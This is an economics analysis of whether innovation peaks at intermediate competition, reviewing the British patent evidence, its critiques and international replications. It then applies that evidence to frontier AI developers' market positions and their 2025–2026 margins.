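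*Competition and product innovation in dynamic oligopoly* (Goettler and Gordon, 2013) models a market where firms invest to improve their products, new firms can enter, and leaders keep investing. Competition is tougher when buyers choose more by quality and less by personal taste. At first, making competition tougher leads both the leader and its closest rival to invest more, because better quality wins more customers. Beyond a certain point, the leader defends its position so strongly that the rival gives up, and the leader then invests less because no one is close behind. At the toughest level of competition simulated, a single firm had the market to itself 62 per cent of the time.

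The peak in this model depends on entry and exit. When Goettler and Gordon fixed the number of firms at two, three or four, more competition always reduced innovation. When they let some newcomers enter with quality equal to the leader's, the decline in innovation at high competition became small, and it disappeared if such entry was likely enough. Making it easier for laggards to catch up moved the peak toward tougher competition, as in the 2005 model.

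*Competing Bandits* (2020) finds an inverted U in a model where two firms learn from their customers what works best. Each firm chooses a learning method. A better method spends some time trying uncertain options, which can make the firm look worse at first. If customers choose a firm at random, neither firm gains by adopting the better method. If every customer goes to whichever firm looks best at the moment, a firm that looks worse gets no customers, so both stick to the option that currently seems best. Firms adopt the better method only when competition is moderate.

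## Whether industry data show a peak at intermediate competition

Economists reported an inverted U well before the 2005 model offered an explanation for it. Scherer (1967) studied large American companies and allowed for a curved relationship. Aghion and colleagues describe his result in one place as an inverted U in competition, and in another as patenting that rises with company size but less steeply among the largest companies. These are different findings, since a large company can face strong competition. *Rationalizing Scherer's prophecy of an inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation* (2014) nevertheless credits him with the inverted U.

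Most researchers after Scherer fitted straight lines, which cannot show a peak. Some found that innovation rose with competition, and others found that it fell. Symeonidis's *Competition, innovation and the use of innovations* mentions a study of early twentieth-century American industry in which market power promoted innovation, and British studies from the 1990s in which competition promoted it.

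### The British test

Aghion and colleagues used 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. They took every company whose name began with A to L, added all the large research spenders, and dropped those with big mergers or missing data. The alphabetical rule is probably harmless, but adding the large spenders tilts the sample towards research-heavy firms. They sorted the companies into 17 industries, such as chemicals, motor vehicles and textiles. Each of the 354 observations is one industry in one year.

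They measure innovation by the average number of citation-weighted patents per company. The patents come from the US patent office, where British firms with valuable inventions usually applied. They measure competition as one minus the average profit margin of all listed companies in the industry. The margin averaged about 5 per cent, and ranged from 13 per cent in office and computing machinery in 1973 to less than 1 per cent in motor vehicles in 1982.

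They then fitted this equation, in which c is competition:

expected patents = exp(β₁c + β₂c² + industry effect + year effect)

If β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative, patenting rises with competition, peaks at c = −β₁/(2β₂) and then falls. The industry effect allows each industry its own usual level of patenting, so the equation does not compare chemicals with textiles. The year effect removes changes common to all industries. The result therefore depends on how an industry's patenting changes when its margin changes.

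In the version that Aghion and colleagues prefer, β₁ is 387.46 and β₂ is −204.55. This puts the peak at 0.947, a margin of about 5.3 per cent. The median industry is at 0.95, so industries lie on both sides of the peak. A straight line through the same data would slope upwards, as in the earlier British studies.

On the fitted curve, patenting is about 30 per cent of its peak level at the weakest competition in the data and about 69 per cent at the toughest. The model cannot produce such large differences, because in the model, peak innovation is never more than about 10 per cent above the level at either end. If the ends of the fitted curve are right, most of the bend must come from something other than industries moving between the level and unlevel states.

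But few industries are near the ends of the curve. An industry one standard deviation below the average level of competition patents about 8 per cent less than one at the peak, and an industry one standard deviation above the average patents about 13 per cent less. Most of the data therefore lie on the nearly flat top of the curve, and a small number of observations determine how far it falls on either side.

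Aghion and colleagues also checked whether the inverted U depended on how they ran the test. Competition may take years to affect patenting, so they repeated the test with averages over about five years, which left 67 observations and put the peak at a competition level of 0.943. A more flexible curve also rose and then fell. In each of the four industries that patented most, they found part or all of an inverted U.

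### Using policy changes to identify cause

A link between margins and patents does not show which one causes the other. A firm with a successful invention can charge more, so innovation can raise margins and make competition look weaker. Accounting can have the opposite effect, because companies usually deduct research spending before they report operating profit, so an industry that does more research can look more competitive than it is.

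Aghion and colleagues therefore looked for changes in competition that did not result from an industry's own innovation. They used the Thatcher government's privatisations, which affected steel, telecoms and cars among others, and cases in which the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, then Britain's competition authority, had forced an industry to change, as it did in brewing in 1986 and textiles in 1989. They also used the European Union's Single Market Programme of 1988, which removed barriers to trade between member countries. The European Commission had ranked industries by how much it expected the programme to affect them, so the researchers knew where competition should increase most. They added data on the same industries in the United States and France, such as imports and productivity.

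Economists call such outside influences instruments. Aghion and colleagues used them to predict each industry's level of competition. They then added the unpredicted part to the patent equation as a separate term, which should absorb any effect of innovation on competition. The coefficients hardly changed, at 385.13 and −204.83, and the peak moved only to 0.940. The separate term was too small and imprecise to distinguish from zero, so there was no clear sign that innovation had distorted the original estimate.

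This check works only if the instruments affect patenting solely through competition. Correa (2011) argues in *Innovation & Competition in a Memory Process* that many of them do not. One aim of privatisation was to cut costs, and cutting costs can involve innovation. And if British, French and American firms are racing for the same patents, research abroad can affect British patenting directly. A statistical test on all 36 instruments rejected the assumption that they were valid.

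Correa then kept nine instruments that passed the test. With these, the peak moved to 0.88, close to the weakest competition in the data, so patenting fell with competition over almost the whole range. This is weak evidence for a falling curve, because Correa chose the nine for having the least connection with the unexplained part of patenting, which made them very likely to pass. They also predict competition poorly. Their joint F-statistic, a measure of predictive strength, is 3.5, and economists usually want at least 10. The full set reaches only 4.8. Correa's objection therefore weakens the evidence on cause more than it establishes a different curve.

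### A break in the early 1980s

In October 1982, the United States created the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit to hear all patent appeals. Some economists argue that patents then became easier to get and worse in quality. Correa suspected that this had affected the British companies, since their patents were American. In *Innovation and competition* (2012), he reported that patenting rose with competition from 1973 to 1982 and had no relationship with it from 1983 to 1994, so neither period showed an inverted U.

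The year effects in the equation would remove a change that affected all industries equally, but not one that mattered more to industries that rely heavily on patents. Correa offers the court as a hypothesis and does not test it against other events of the early 1980s. His thesis is also inconsistent about whether the break remains when he uses only the nine instruments.

Splitting the data leaves 160 observations in the earlier period and 194 in the later one, so the estimates for each period are less precise than those for the full sample. The later coefficients still have the signs of an inverted U, with a peak at 0.932, but they are too uncertain to rule out a flat line. This does not show that competition had no effect.

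Another difficulty for the 2005 study is that almost all the British policy changes it relies on happened after 1982. They therefore provide little information about the earlier years, for which Correa found a clear relationship. He could not detect one in the later years.

### Does the curve have to turn down?

In October 2025, soon after Aghion and Howitt shared the Nobel prize, the statistician Andrew Gelman published *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation*, using data that Bloom, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, had put online. He first objected that the formula has a squared term, so a fitted curve that rises and then levels off must eventually turn down, even if the real relationship only flattens.

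Gelman also objected that the study understated its uncertainty. It used a Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, but patent counts vary much more than that. When he corrected for this and left out the industry effects, the standard error of the squared term more than tripled and the evidence for a bend disappeared. When he put the industry effects back, the squared term was about two to four standard errors from zero, depending on the method, which is reasonably strong evidence for a bend.

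He then replaced the formula with a "hinge", two straight lines joined by a smooth bend. Each line could slope up or down, so the curve could level off without falling. He generated 4,000 versions of it that were consistent with the data, and the right-hand line sloped down in every one. The downturn therefore comes from the data, not from the squared term. However, he had to fix the sharpness of the bend in advance, and some other values for it made the calculation unreliable. In a short formal version, *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, he put the probability of a rise followed by a fall at over 99 per cent.

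All these estimates assume that every industry has the same curve, shifted up or down. Gelman wrote that the inverted U would disappear if each industry had its own curve, but that there are too few observations to estimate 17 of them. A reader of his post fitted separate curves and found mostly flat lines, except that patenting rose with competition in office and computing machinery and fell in metal manufacturing and motor vehicles. The reader said the inverted U almost disappeared without those three industries.

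The rising and falling sides of the pooled curve come largely from different industries, since office and computing machinery had the highest margins and motor vehicles the lowest. This would explain why the curve bends. The curve may still be right if each industry shows only part of a common relationship. But in no single industry does innovation clearly rise and then fall as that industry's own competition increases.

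### Patents as a measure of innovation

Gelman's larger doubt is whether changes in an industry's patenting over time reflect changes in its innovation. This is a serious objection because the industry effects make the study depend on those changes. Some of his specific worries have a simple explanation, though. He was puzzled that furniture had so many patents, but he had read the British industry codes as American, and Correa's list shows that the code he took for furniture stands for chemicals.

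Griffith and Van Reenen compare measures of innovation. A patent may protect a technology worth billions or a minor improvement worth almost nothing. Counting citations helps if other inventors cite valuable patents more often. Research spending has a natural unit, money, but it measures the input to innovation rather than the output. Productivity covers more of the economy, but it also rises when firms adopt existing technology, improve their management or raise their prices.

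Aghion and colleagues repeated their test with research spending instead of patents. The curve was again an inverted U, but it was not statistically significant. British companies did not have to report research spending before 1990, so the sample was much smaller. Griffith and Van Reenen count this result as a sign that the inverted U is robust. That seems generous, because the evidence is weakest for research spending, which is closer than patents to what firms choose in the model.

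### Results from other countries

Hashmi (2013) repeated the test on publicly traded American manufacturing companies from 1973 to 2001. He also used citation-weighted patents and a measure of competition based on prices and costs. His instrument was the exchange rate, weighted by each industry's trade. When the dollar rises, foreign goods become cheaper in the United States, so industries with many imports face more competition regardless of their own research.

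He found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased. To reconcile this with the British result, he assumed that firms within an industry were technologically closer to each other in Britain than in the United States. Under that assumption, his extended version of the model can give an inverted U in Britain and a decline in the United States. His data supported the assumption, but he noted that differences between the samples might also explain the results. Since the extended model can also produce a steady rise, fitting both countries is only weak evidence for it.

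Correa's thesis includes a different American test, written with Carmine Ornaghi, of 220 industries from 1991 to 2003. Patenting rose with competition. Citations also rose in industries where past innovation helped predict later innovation, but in other industries they fell once competition was high.

The largest replication is Japanese. Yagi and Managi (2013) used about 95,000 yearly observations of companies in 60 industries, from 1964 to 2006. With all the companies together and one curve for everyone, they found an inverted U, but it did not survive most of their further tests:

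| Test on the Japanese data | Result |
|---|---|
| One curve, companies compared with each other | Inverted U |
| One curve, each company compared with its own usual level | Inverted U |
| Industry averages, each industry compared with its own usual level | No inverted U |
| A separate curve for each industry, companies compared with each other | Inverted U in 19 of 60 industries |
| A separate curve for each industry, each company compared with its own usual level | Inverted U in one industry, mining |
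| Exchange rates as instruments | No inverted U; patenting falls as competition rises |

The test on industry averages is the closest to the British one because it also uses industry effects. A weakness of the Japanese study is that Yagi and Managi used the logarithm of patents, which is undefined at zero, so they replaced each zero with 0.0001. On that scale, the step from no patents to one is as large as the step from one to 10,000. Their results may therefore reflect which companies patent at all more than how much they patent.

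Other studies suggest that the answer depends on how one measures competition. Yagi and Managi describe a Swedish study of research spending in the 1990s that found an inverted U with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares, but not with profit margins. *Do Competitive Markets Stimulate Innovation?* (Inui, Kawakami and Miyagawa, 2008) also found an inverted U in Japanese manufacturing using the Herfindahl index. *Does Competition Improve Industrial Productivity?* (Ambashi) looked at productivity growth instead of patents and found that competition, measured by margins, raised it in Japanese manufacturing between 1980 and 2008.

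The closest thing to a reply from the 2005 team is a 2021 survey by one of its members, Griffith, and Van Reenen. They list supporting studies from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, and contrary ones from the United States, Sweden and Japan, along with Correa's. A Spanish study found that innovation rose with competition. They conclude that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well", but that the relationship is more often positive than negative. The survey predates Gelman's reanalysis and does not address his point about separate curves for each industry.

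### Where the peak lies

The coefficients in these studies show where each curve turns:

| Study and method | Competition at the peak | Margin at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues, preferred version | 0.947 | 5.3% |
| Aghion and colleagues, with instruments | 0.940 | 6.0% |
| Gelman, squared term, logarithm of patents | 0.946 | 5.4% |
| Correa, nine instruments | 0.880 | 12.0% |
| Correa, 1973 to 1982 only | 0.997 | 0.3% |
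| Yagi and Managi, companies compared with each other | 0.978 | 2.2% |
| Yagi and Managi, each company compared with its own usual level | 1.000 | 0% |

The estimates in the first three rows are close, but they all use the same 354 observations and assume a single curve. In Correa's estimate for 1973 to 1982, patenting was still rising at the highest level of competition in the data, so the peak is a projection beyond that range.

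In the last row, the peak is at zero profit, so the companies on the falling side were losing money. They may have patented less because they were short of cash or shrinking. Yagi and Managi measured competition in these company-level tests by each company's own margin, so they could not distinguish a badly run company from one in a fiercely competitive industry.

The rising side of the curve has broader support than the falling side. In most of the British evidence and several foreign studies, innovation increases with competition when competition is weak to moderate. The decline at high competition appears in the pooled British data regardless of the formula, but it depends on a few industries and on the assumption that all industries share one curve.

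Even if the peak exists, the figure of about 5 per cent is the margin at which one group of British manufacturers patented most in the 1970s, 1980s and early 1990s. The figure also depends on accounting choices, such as Aghion and colleagues' assumption that capital cost every company 8.5 per cent a year. Their model puts the peak at different margins in other industries. In the worked example, total innovation peaks at an average margin of 10 per cent, and raising the copying rate from 0.15 to 0.25 lowers the margin at the peak from about 12 per cent to about 8. An industry's margin alone therefore cannot show which side of the peak the industry is on.

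## Evidence that level and lagging firms respond differently

The 2005 model rests on the claim that when competition gets tougher, firms that are level with a rival should innovate more and firms that are behind should innovate less. This claim is narrower than the inverted U and easier to test. Economists can look for the difference whether or not innovation across whole industries follows a curve.

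### The split in the British data

Aghion and colleagues looked for this difference in the same 17 British industries. They measured how far each company's productivity (its output relative to all its inputs) fell short of that of the best company in its industry. If the best company gets 100 units of output from its inputs and another gets 70 from the same inputs, the gap is 0.3. They then averaged the gaps within each industry.

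The technology gap widened with competition, as the model predicts. Industries with margins one percentage point lower had gaps about 2.9 points wider. Within the same industry over time, the figure was about 0.9 points, a little over two standard errors from zero. But Aghion and colleagues did not use the policy changes in this test, so it does not show that competition caused the gap to widen.

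They also predicted a higher and steeper inverted U in industries where firms are more level. In their figure, the curve for industries with below-median gaps does lie above the curve for all industries and bends more sharply. The coefficients in their table, which come from all 354 observations, do not match the figure. At a competition level of 0.95, the coefficients imply that an industry with a gap of 0.5 produces 8 or 9 per cent more patents than an industry with no gap, and that the two curves bend almost equally sharply. The table lists no separate term for the gap, and adding one could change the difference in height but not the similar bend. The peak does move in the predicted direction as the gap closes, but only from 0.948 to 0.952.

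The two terms that involve the gap are jointly significant (p = 0.02), though neither is significant alone. So the gap probably matters in some way, but the table does not show that level industries respond more strongly. *Competitive Pressure, Innovation, and Trade Protection* (Liebman and Reynolds, 2018) reports that Hashmi found no difference between level and unlevel industries in American data. The industry data therefore give only weak support to either effect.

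### A laboratory test

Researchers cannot choose which real firms start ahead or behind, but they can assign those positions to players in a laboratory. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) turned the model into a computer game that pairs of people, mostly students in Zurich, played for money.

In each round, one player could buy a chance of moving up one technological step. A 30 per cent chance cost 54 points and a 60 per cent chance cost 216. A player in the lead then received 200 points, worth one Swiss franc, and a player who was behind received nothing. Level players received 100 points each with no competition and nothing with full competition. A player who was behind also had 30 percentage points added to their chance of success for free, to represent copying.

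In the first of two experiments, with 86 participants, the computer decided at random whether a pair started level or with one player ahead. It also ended the game at random. In some sessions, each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, and in others an 80 per cent chance. The researchers analysed only the decisions for the opening round, because after that a player's position depends partly on how well he or she has played. Going from no competition to full competition changed the chance of success that players bought as follows:

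| Position | Game likely to continue | Game likely to end soon |
|---|---|---|
| Level | up about 10 points (35%) | up about 6 points (28%) |
| Behind | down about 6 points (20%) | down about 11 points (42%) |

All four changes are statistically significant, and they are the clearest evidence for both the escape-competition effect and the Schumpeterian effect. They also show that the Schumpeterian effect is weaker when players expect the game to last, because a player who catches up has time to take the lead.

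In the second experiment, 118 participants each played 50 rounds at three levels of competition. The share of rounds in which pairs were level was about ten percentage points lower under full competition than under none, which supports the composition effect. But total innovation rose with competition instead of peaking at the intermediate level. The leader in each pair reached an average technology level of 11.7 with no competition, 12.2 with intermediate competition and 13.5 with full competition. Leaders in this experiment could keep extending their lead, as in the 2000 model, where innovation also usually kept rising with competition.

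In the early rounds of the second experiment, players who were behind invested more when competition was tougher, which does not fit the theory. The pattern reversed only towards the end. The researchers attribute the early pattern to players thinking ahead to the contest after they caught up. In the 2005 formulas, however, that motive is never strong enough to outweigh the lower reward for catching up, whatever the interest rate. The researchers do not treat the early pattern as causal, because by then the players' positions were no longer random.

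The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers set the payoffs themselves. The results show that people who face the model's incentives respond much as the model predicts, but not that competition in real markets changes firms' profits as the model assumes.

### Foreign entry into British industries

Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity*, studied what happened to existing British factories when foreign companies opened new ones in the same industry. Foreign entrants usually have advanced technology. Their arrival should encourage innovation by existing firms near the technological frontier, which can hope to survive by innovating, and discourage it by firms far behind, which have little chance either way.

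The data cover 5,161 factories and other establishments in 180 industries between 1987 and 1993. The researchers measured entry by the share of an industry's workers employed at new foreign-owned sites, and distance from the frontier by comparing labour productivity in each British industry with that of its American counterpart. Foreign firms may choose industries where local rivals are weak, so the researchers used the same kinds of policy change as the 2005 study to isolate changes in entry that did not depend on local performance.

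A one-standard-deviation increase in entry (half a percentage point of employment) raised later growth in labour productivity by about 2 percentage points in industries near the frontier and by 0.7 points in those at the median distance, but lowered it by 0.6 points in those far from the frontier. The estimates imply that the effect turns negative when an industry is about 40 per cent behind the frontier on the study's measure. Patents followed the same pattern in a separate sample of 174 listed companies, where the effect turned negative at about 30 per cent.

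The industries furthest behind had the smallest productivity gains, which suggests that local firms did not gain mainly by learning from the newcomers. If they had, those industries should usually have gained most, because they had the most to learn. New sites opened by British firms had no detectable effect on existing firms. The researchers expected this, since domestic entrants are usually small and rarely at the frontier.

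This is good evidence for an escape effect among strong firms and somewhat weaker evidence for discouragement among weak ones. But it tests a model that is closely related to the 2005 one, not the same. It measures the distance between a British industry and an American one, so two British firms could both be far behind the frontier and still level with each other. The researchers found that the effect of pressure from advanced newcomers varied with this distance, but they found no significant difference when they measured competition by profit margins.

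### Chinese imports in Europe and America

Studies disagree about how the rapid growth of Chinese exports affected innovation by manufacturers in rich countries. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, followed companies in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007. When China's share of an industry's imports rose by ten percentage points, the industry's surviving firms took out about 3.2 per cent more patents. They also used more computers per worker and became more productive. Firms with few patents or low productivity shrank and closed faster than the rest.

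To check that imports were the cause, Bloom and colleagues looked at clothing and textiles, where Europe removed its quotas on Chinese goods after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The estimated effect there was nearly six times as large.

In *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found the opposite among American companies between 1991 and 2007. When Chinese imports rose by one per cent of the domestic market, firms' patents fell by about 1.35 per cent. Research spending, sales and employment fell too. The comparable European figure for patents, with imports measured against domestic production, is a rise of about 0.14 per cent. To exclude changes that began in the United States, Autor and colleagues used China's sales to eight other rich countries to predict its sales to America. Patents by universities and governments did not fall,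 so a shortage of new ideas in the affected fields probably doesn't explain the decline in company patents.

Autor and colleagues suggest that the two results may both be right. Like Hashmi, they point to wider technological gaps in American industries, which would mean that Chinese competition met more laggards in the United States and more level firms in Europe. They compared stronger and weaker American firms within the same industry, using sales per worker, capital per worker, profitability and debt. On all four measures, patenting fell more at weaker firms, although the difference was statistically significant only for capital per worker. Patenting fell less at stronger firms but did not rise, so the American evidence supports the Schumpeterian effect but not the escape-competition effect.

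A simpler possibility is that the European increase in patents did not happen. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, found coding errors in an important check on that result. After correcting the errors, they found no significant relationship between Chinese competition and patents. In a plainer summary for FREE Policy Briefs, they conclude that a significant rise in European innovation is unlikely but call for more research.

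Campbell and Mau also object that Bloom and colleagues added one to every patent count before taking logarithms, which introduces bias. Adding one makes a drop from 2 patents to 1 look like a fall of a third instead of a half, but it barely changes a drop from 100 to 50. The industries that quotas had protected were mostly low-tech ones with few patents. If patenting was falling everywhere, these industries would seem to hold up better than others even if competition had no effect on them.

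The two studies also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model:

- Bloom and colleagues' patent estimates cover only firms that survived, while the American sample includes any firm that patented at the start or the end of a period. If competition closes weak firms, leaving them out makes its effect look better.
- Trends matter a great deal. American patenting in computers was already booming before Chinese computer imports surged, and the link between imports and patents turned clearly negative only after Autor and colleagues allowed for separate trends in computers and chemicals. When Bloom and colleagues allowed for industry trends in Europe, their estimate fell from 3.2 to 1.9 per cent.
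- The shock may have been milder in Europe. Autor and colleagues cite research on Germany, where trade with China was more balanced and did much less damage to jobs.

The criticisms and differences in method seem to explain at least as much of the disagreement as the gap between leaders and laggards does. The American fall in patents is the more secure of the two findings, since Autor and colleagues also found it with two other measures based on trade policy, one of which was the end of the textile quotas. The dispute over patents does not affect the European study's evidence that weak firms shrank and closed.

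Neither study closely matches rivalry between level firms. As Bloom and colleagues point out, European companies had a large technological lead over China in these years, so the pressure came from cheaper producers who were behind.

### Processors and hard disks

Studies of a single industry can track each firm's products and prices, which averages across many industries don't show. Two of these studies cover high-technology markets with few firms, so they are the closest match to frontier AI.

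In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) studied PC processors, a market that Intel led with AMD as its only serious rival. They estimated a model of how the two firms set prices and invested and how buyers decided when to upgrade, then simulated the market with Intel alone. In the simulation, processor quality improved 4.2 per cent faster than with AMD, but higher prices cost consumers about 12 billion dollars a year.

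The main reason is that processors last for years. A monopolist that stopped improving them would soon have little to sell, because most customers would already own one. Intel would therefore have to compete with its own past products even without a rival, and AMD's presence mainly lowered the price Intel could charge for an improvement. This resembles Schumpeter's argument about reward, but it applies to a leader, and leaders do no research in the 2005 model. The study therefore does not directly support either of that model's two effects. Its result is also a simulation, since Intel never had the market to itself in the period studied. Most AI developers sell continuing access to their models, not a product that customers own for years, so this incentive to keep innovating would probably be weaker for a monopolist in AI.

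Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, studied makers of hard disk drives, whose number fell from about a dozen to three over twenty years, largely through mergers. They estimated a model in which firms choose whether to invest, merge or leave, and found that innovation rises as the first few firms are added and then levels off. Their simulations suggest that blocking mergers once only three firms are left strikes about the right balance. Stricter rules would preserve more competition, but would also reduce the value of entering and staying in the industry, because selling to a rival is one way owners get their money back.

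This fits the rising side of an inverted U and gives no sign of a steep fall. It does not test how level and lagging firms differ, because the main change is in the number of firms.

### What to expect with three to five firms

The plateau at three to five firms suggests that losing one firm matters much more when there are three than when there are five. Consistent with this, innovation clearly fell when Gilbert, Riis and Riis simulated a merger from three firms to two.

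Theory gives less certain answers about mergers themselves. Lefouili and Madio point out in *Mergers and Investments* (2025) that a merger lets two firms coordinate their decisions, which differs from having one fewer competitor. They review a model by Federico and colleagues in which identical laboratories race to discover a new product. Two laboratories that merge do less research, because a second success would take sales from the first. Their rivals respond by doing more, and total research falls only if the market is concentrated enough. A later model by D'Annunzio and colleagues covers mergers that reduce three firms to two. Either the merged firm or the remaining rival may do less research, but never both, and consumers are always worse off in the simulations.

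The number of firms may also overstate how much competition there is. If one of five firms is far ahead and three are far behind, the evidence on laggards suggests that tougher competition will make those three cut their research or leave the market. If four of the five are close together, the laboratory and entry studies suggest that it will push all four to do more research. The number of firms close to the lead therefore matters more than the number in the market.

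The patience of a firm's investors also matters. In the laboratory, full competition discouraged lagging players much less when the game was likely to continue. A lagging firm with patient investors should therefore keep up more of its research than one that must show a profit within a year or two. If its investors lose patience, the firm may drop out, which can quickly reduce a market of four close rivals to three.

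## How close the frontier AI developers are and what profits they earn

To place frontier AI in the 2005 model, we need to know how far apart the leading developers are and how much their rivalry holds down their profits. The gap between them has narrowed a great deal since 2023. Their profits are harder to interpret because they depend on which costs one counts.

### From one leader to a cluster

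OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no other company matched it for months. Korinek and Vipra (2024) write in *Concentrating Intelligence* that when they described the market in September 2023, GPT-4 had a significant lead and OpenAI made most of the sales. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4.

Korinek and Vipra rely on the LMSYS leaderboard, on which people compare two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one. The scores work like chess ratings. If model A scores d points more than model B, the chance that people prefer A's answer is

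1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Applied to the scores of November 2024, the formula gives these results:

| Model | Developer | Score | Chance that the top model beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | OpenAI | 1340 | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 1303 | 55% |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 1290 | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 1286 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 1267 | 60% |
| GPT-4, original version | OpenAI | 1186 | 71% |

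Two equally good models would each win half the time, so the top four were nearly equal. But they may differ more on hard tasks than votes on everyday requests show.

Laggards caught up fast. Anthropic briefly took first place in March 2024, a year after GPT-4 came out, and xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI often released an update soon after losing first place, as it did when Google DeepMind overtook it in August 2024. This looks like the escape-competition effect, but a company could produce the same pattern without extra research by holding back finished updates until a rival overtakes it.

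The order of the leading developers was still changing in 2026. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) ranked Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, but warned that the lead could be brief. By the autumn, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged that Anthropic's models had been through a weak period, while OpenAI's new model, Astra, was impressive. These are commentators' judgements, which are weaker evidence than a leaderboard, and Axios based its ranking largely on Anthropic's success with business customers.

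Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 per cent in the quarter that included the rough patch. In the 2005 model, a firm that falls behind sells nothing, but an AI developer that falls slightly behind seems to keep its customers and grow somewhat more slowly.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what the leaders can charge. One of these, Llama 3.1, would have won about 40 per cent of comparisons with the best model in November 2024. By 2026 the strongest pressure of this kind came from China, and *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes cheaper Chinese models as eroding the American developers' commercial edge. A weaker model can do this because customers will pay only so much extra for a better one, just as the laggard's cost limits the leader's price in the 2005 economic model.

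All these comparisons cover released models. Developers also have unreleased models, so two companies with equally good products could be months apart internally. The true gap could be wider than the public one, or the order could be different.

### What the developers earn

Anthropic published the most detailed financial accounts, as it had to before listing on the stock market in November 2026. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

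A developer pays to train a model and then pays again each time the model answers a request. The research group Epoch AI estimated both costs for Anthropic's 2025 operations, using press reports of projections the company made that December. Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion of its $4.5 billion revenue on running models for customers, which left $1.8 billion, a margin of 40 per cent. Training cost $4.1 billion, which produced a loss of $2.3 billion. Staff and other costs raised the loss to $5.2 billion.

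In 2026, Anthropic's revenue at first grew much faster than its costs. From April to June, it made an operating profit of $974 million. From July to September, revenue rose again, to $17 billion, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss to $5 billion spent on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

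Anthropic's net loss for the same three months was far larger, at $23.3 billion. Most of this loss came from convertible notes, which are debt that investors can exchange for shares, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. The net loss is therefore almost no evidence about competition.

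Estimates of Anthropic's margin on serving customers in 2026 vary widely. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put the margin at about 44 per cent for the second quarter. The accounts suggest that this was too low. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that computing cost $5.6 billion in that quarter against revenue of $11.6 billion, which leaves 52 per cent. If the $5.6 billion includes training, the margin on serving customers alone was probably higher. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) cites a much higher figure, which presumably leaves out a large part of the computing costs.

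OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, so its operating loss was larger than its revenue. Anthropic's operating loss was also larger than its revenue that year.

### Reading a Lerner index for a firm that loses money

Applying Aghion and colleagues' measure of competition to these accounts, but without their deduction for the cost of capital, gives these values:

| Developer and period | Revenue | Operating result | Share of revenue | One minus the margin |
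|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1bn | −$20.9bn | −160% | 2.60 |
| Anthropic, 2025 (before depreciation) | $4.5bn | −$5.2bn | −116% | 2.16 |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $11.6bn | +$1.0bn | +8% | 0.92 |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | −3% | 1.03 |

The British industries ranged from 0.87 to just over 0.99, and a value above 1 would mean competition tougher than perfect competition. The 2025 values therefore can't be read as levels of competition, and neither can the 2026 values. Anthropic's value moved from the weak-competition side of the British peak to above 1 in three months, and it would have stayed at 0.92 without the donation charge.

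The marginal cost in the Lerner index excludes training, because a developer trains a model once, however many requests it later answers. Counting only the cost of serving customers, Anthropic's index was about 0.4 in 2025 and probably above 0.5 in 2026, which would indicate much weaker competition than in any of the British industries.

The margin on serving customers is a better guide to the incentive to innovate than overall profit. Profit in the 2005 model is what a firm earns before it pays for research, and most training is closer to research than to production. Firms with equal technology in the model can also run losses, because they expect to profit from a lead later.

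Investors in AI seem to expect the same. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that the share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. That is about 18 times its annualized revenue of $81 billion in October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). That price makes sense only if buyers expect large future profits, which a Lerner index based on this year's accounts cannot include.

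In the model, two level firms split sales of 1, so each has a margin of 2επ₁, where ε is the degree of collusion and π₁ is a leader's profit. Since π₁ is always less than 1, a 50 per cent margin requires an ε above 0.25, and so a level of competition, Δ, below 0.75, which is in the lower half of the model's range. But the model assumes identical products, and some of the margin in AI must come from customers who prefer one AI model to another.

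### Strong rivalry with high margins

In 2024, Korinek and Vipra noted reports that leading developers barely covered the cost of running their models. They described the market as close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same product undercut each other until price equals cost. They also cautioned that it is hard to tell whether a price is below cost in a new industry with high fixed costs and uncertain demand.

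There is still some pressure on prices, but not a price war. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million. That is a little over 3 per cent of the revenue it would otherwise have earned.

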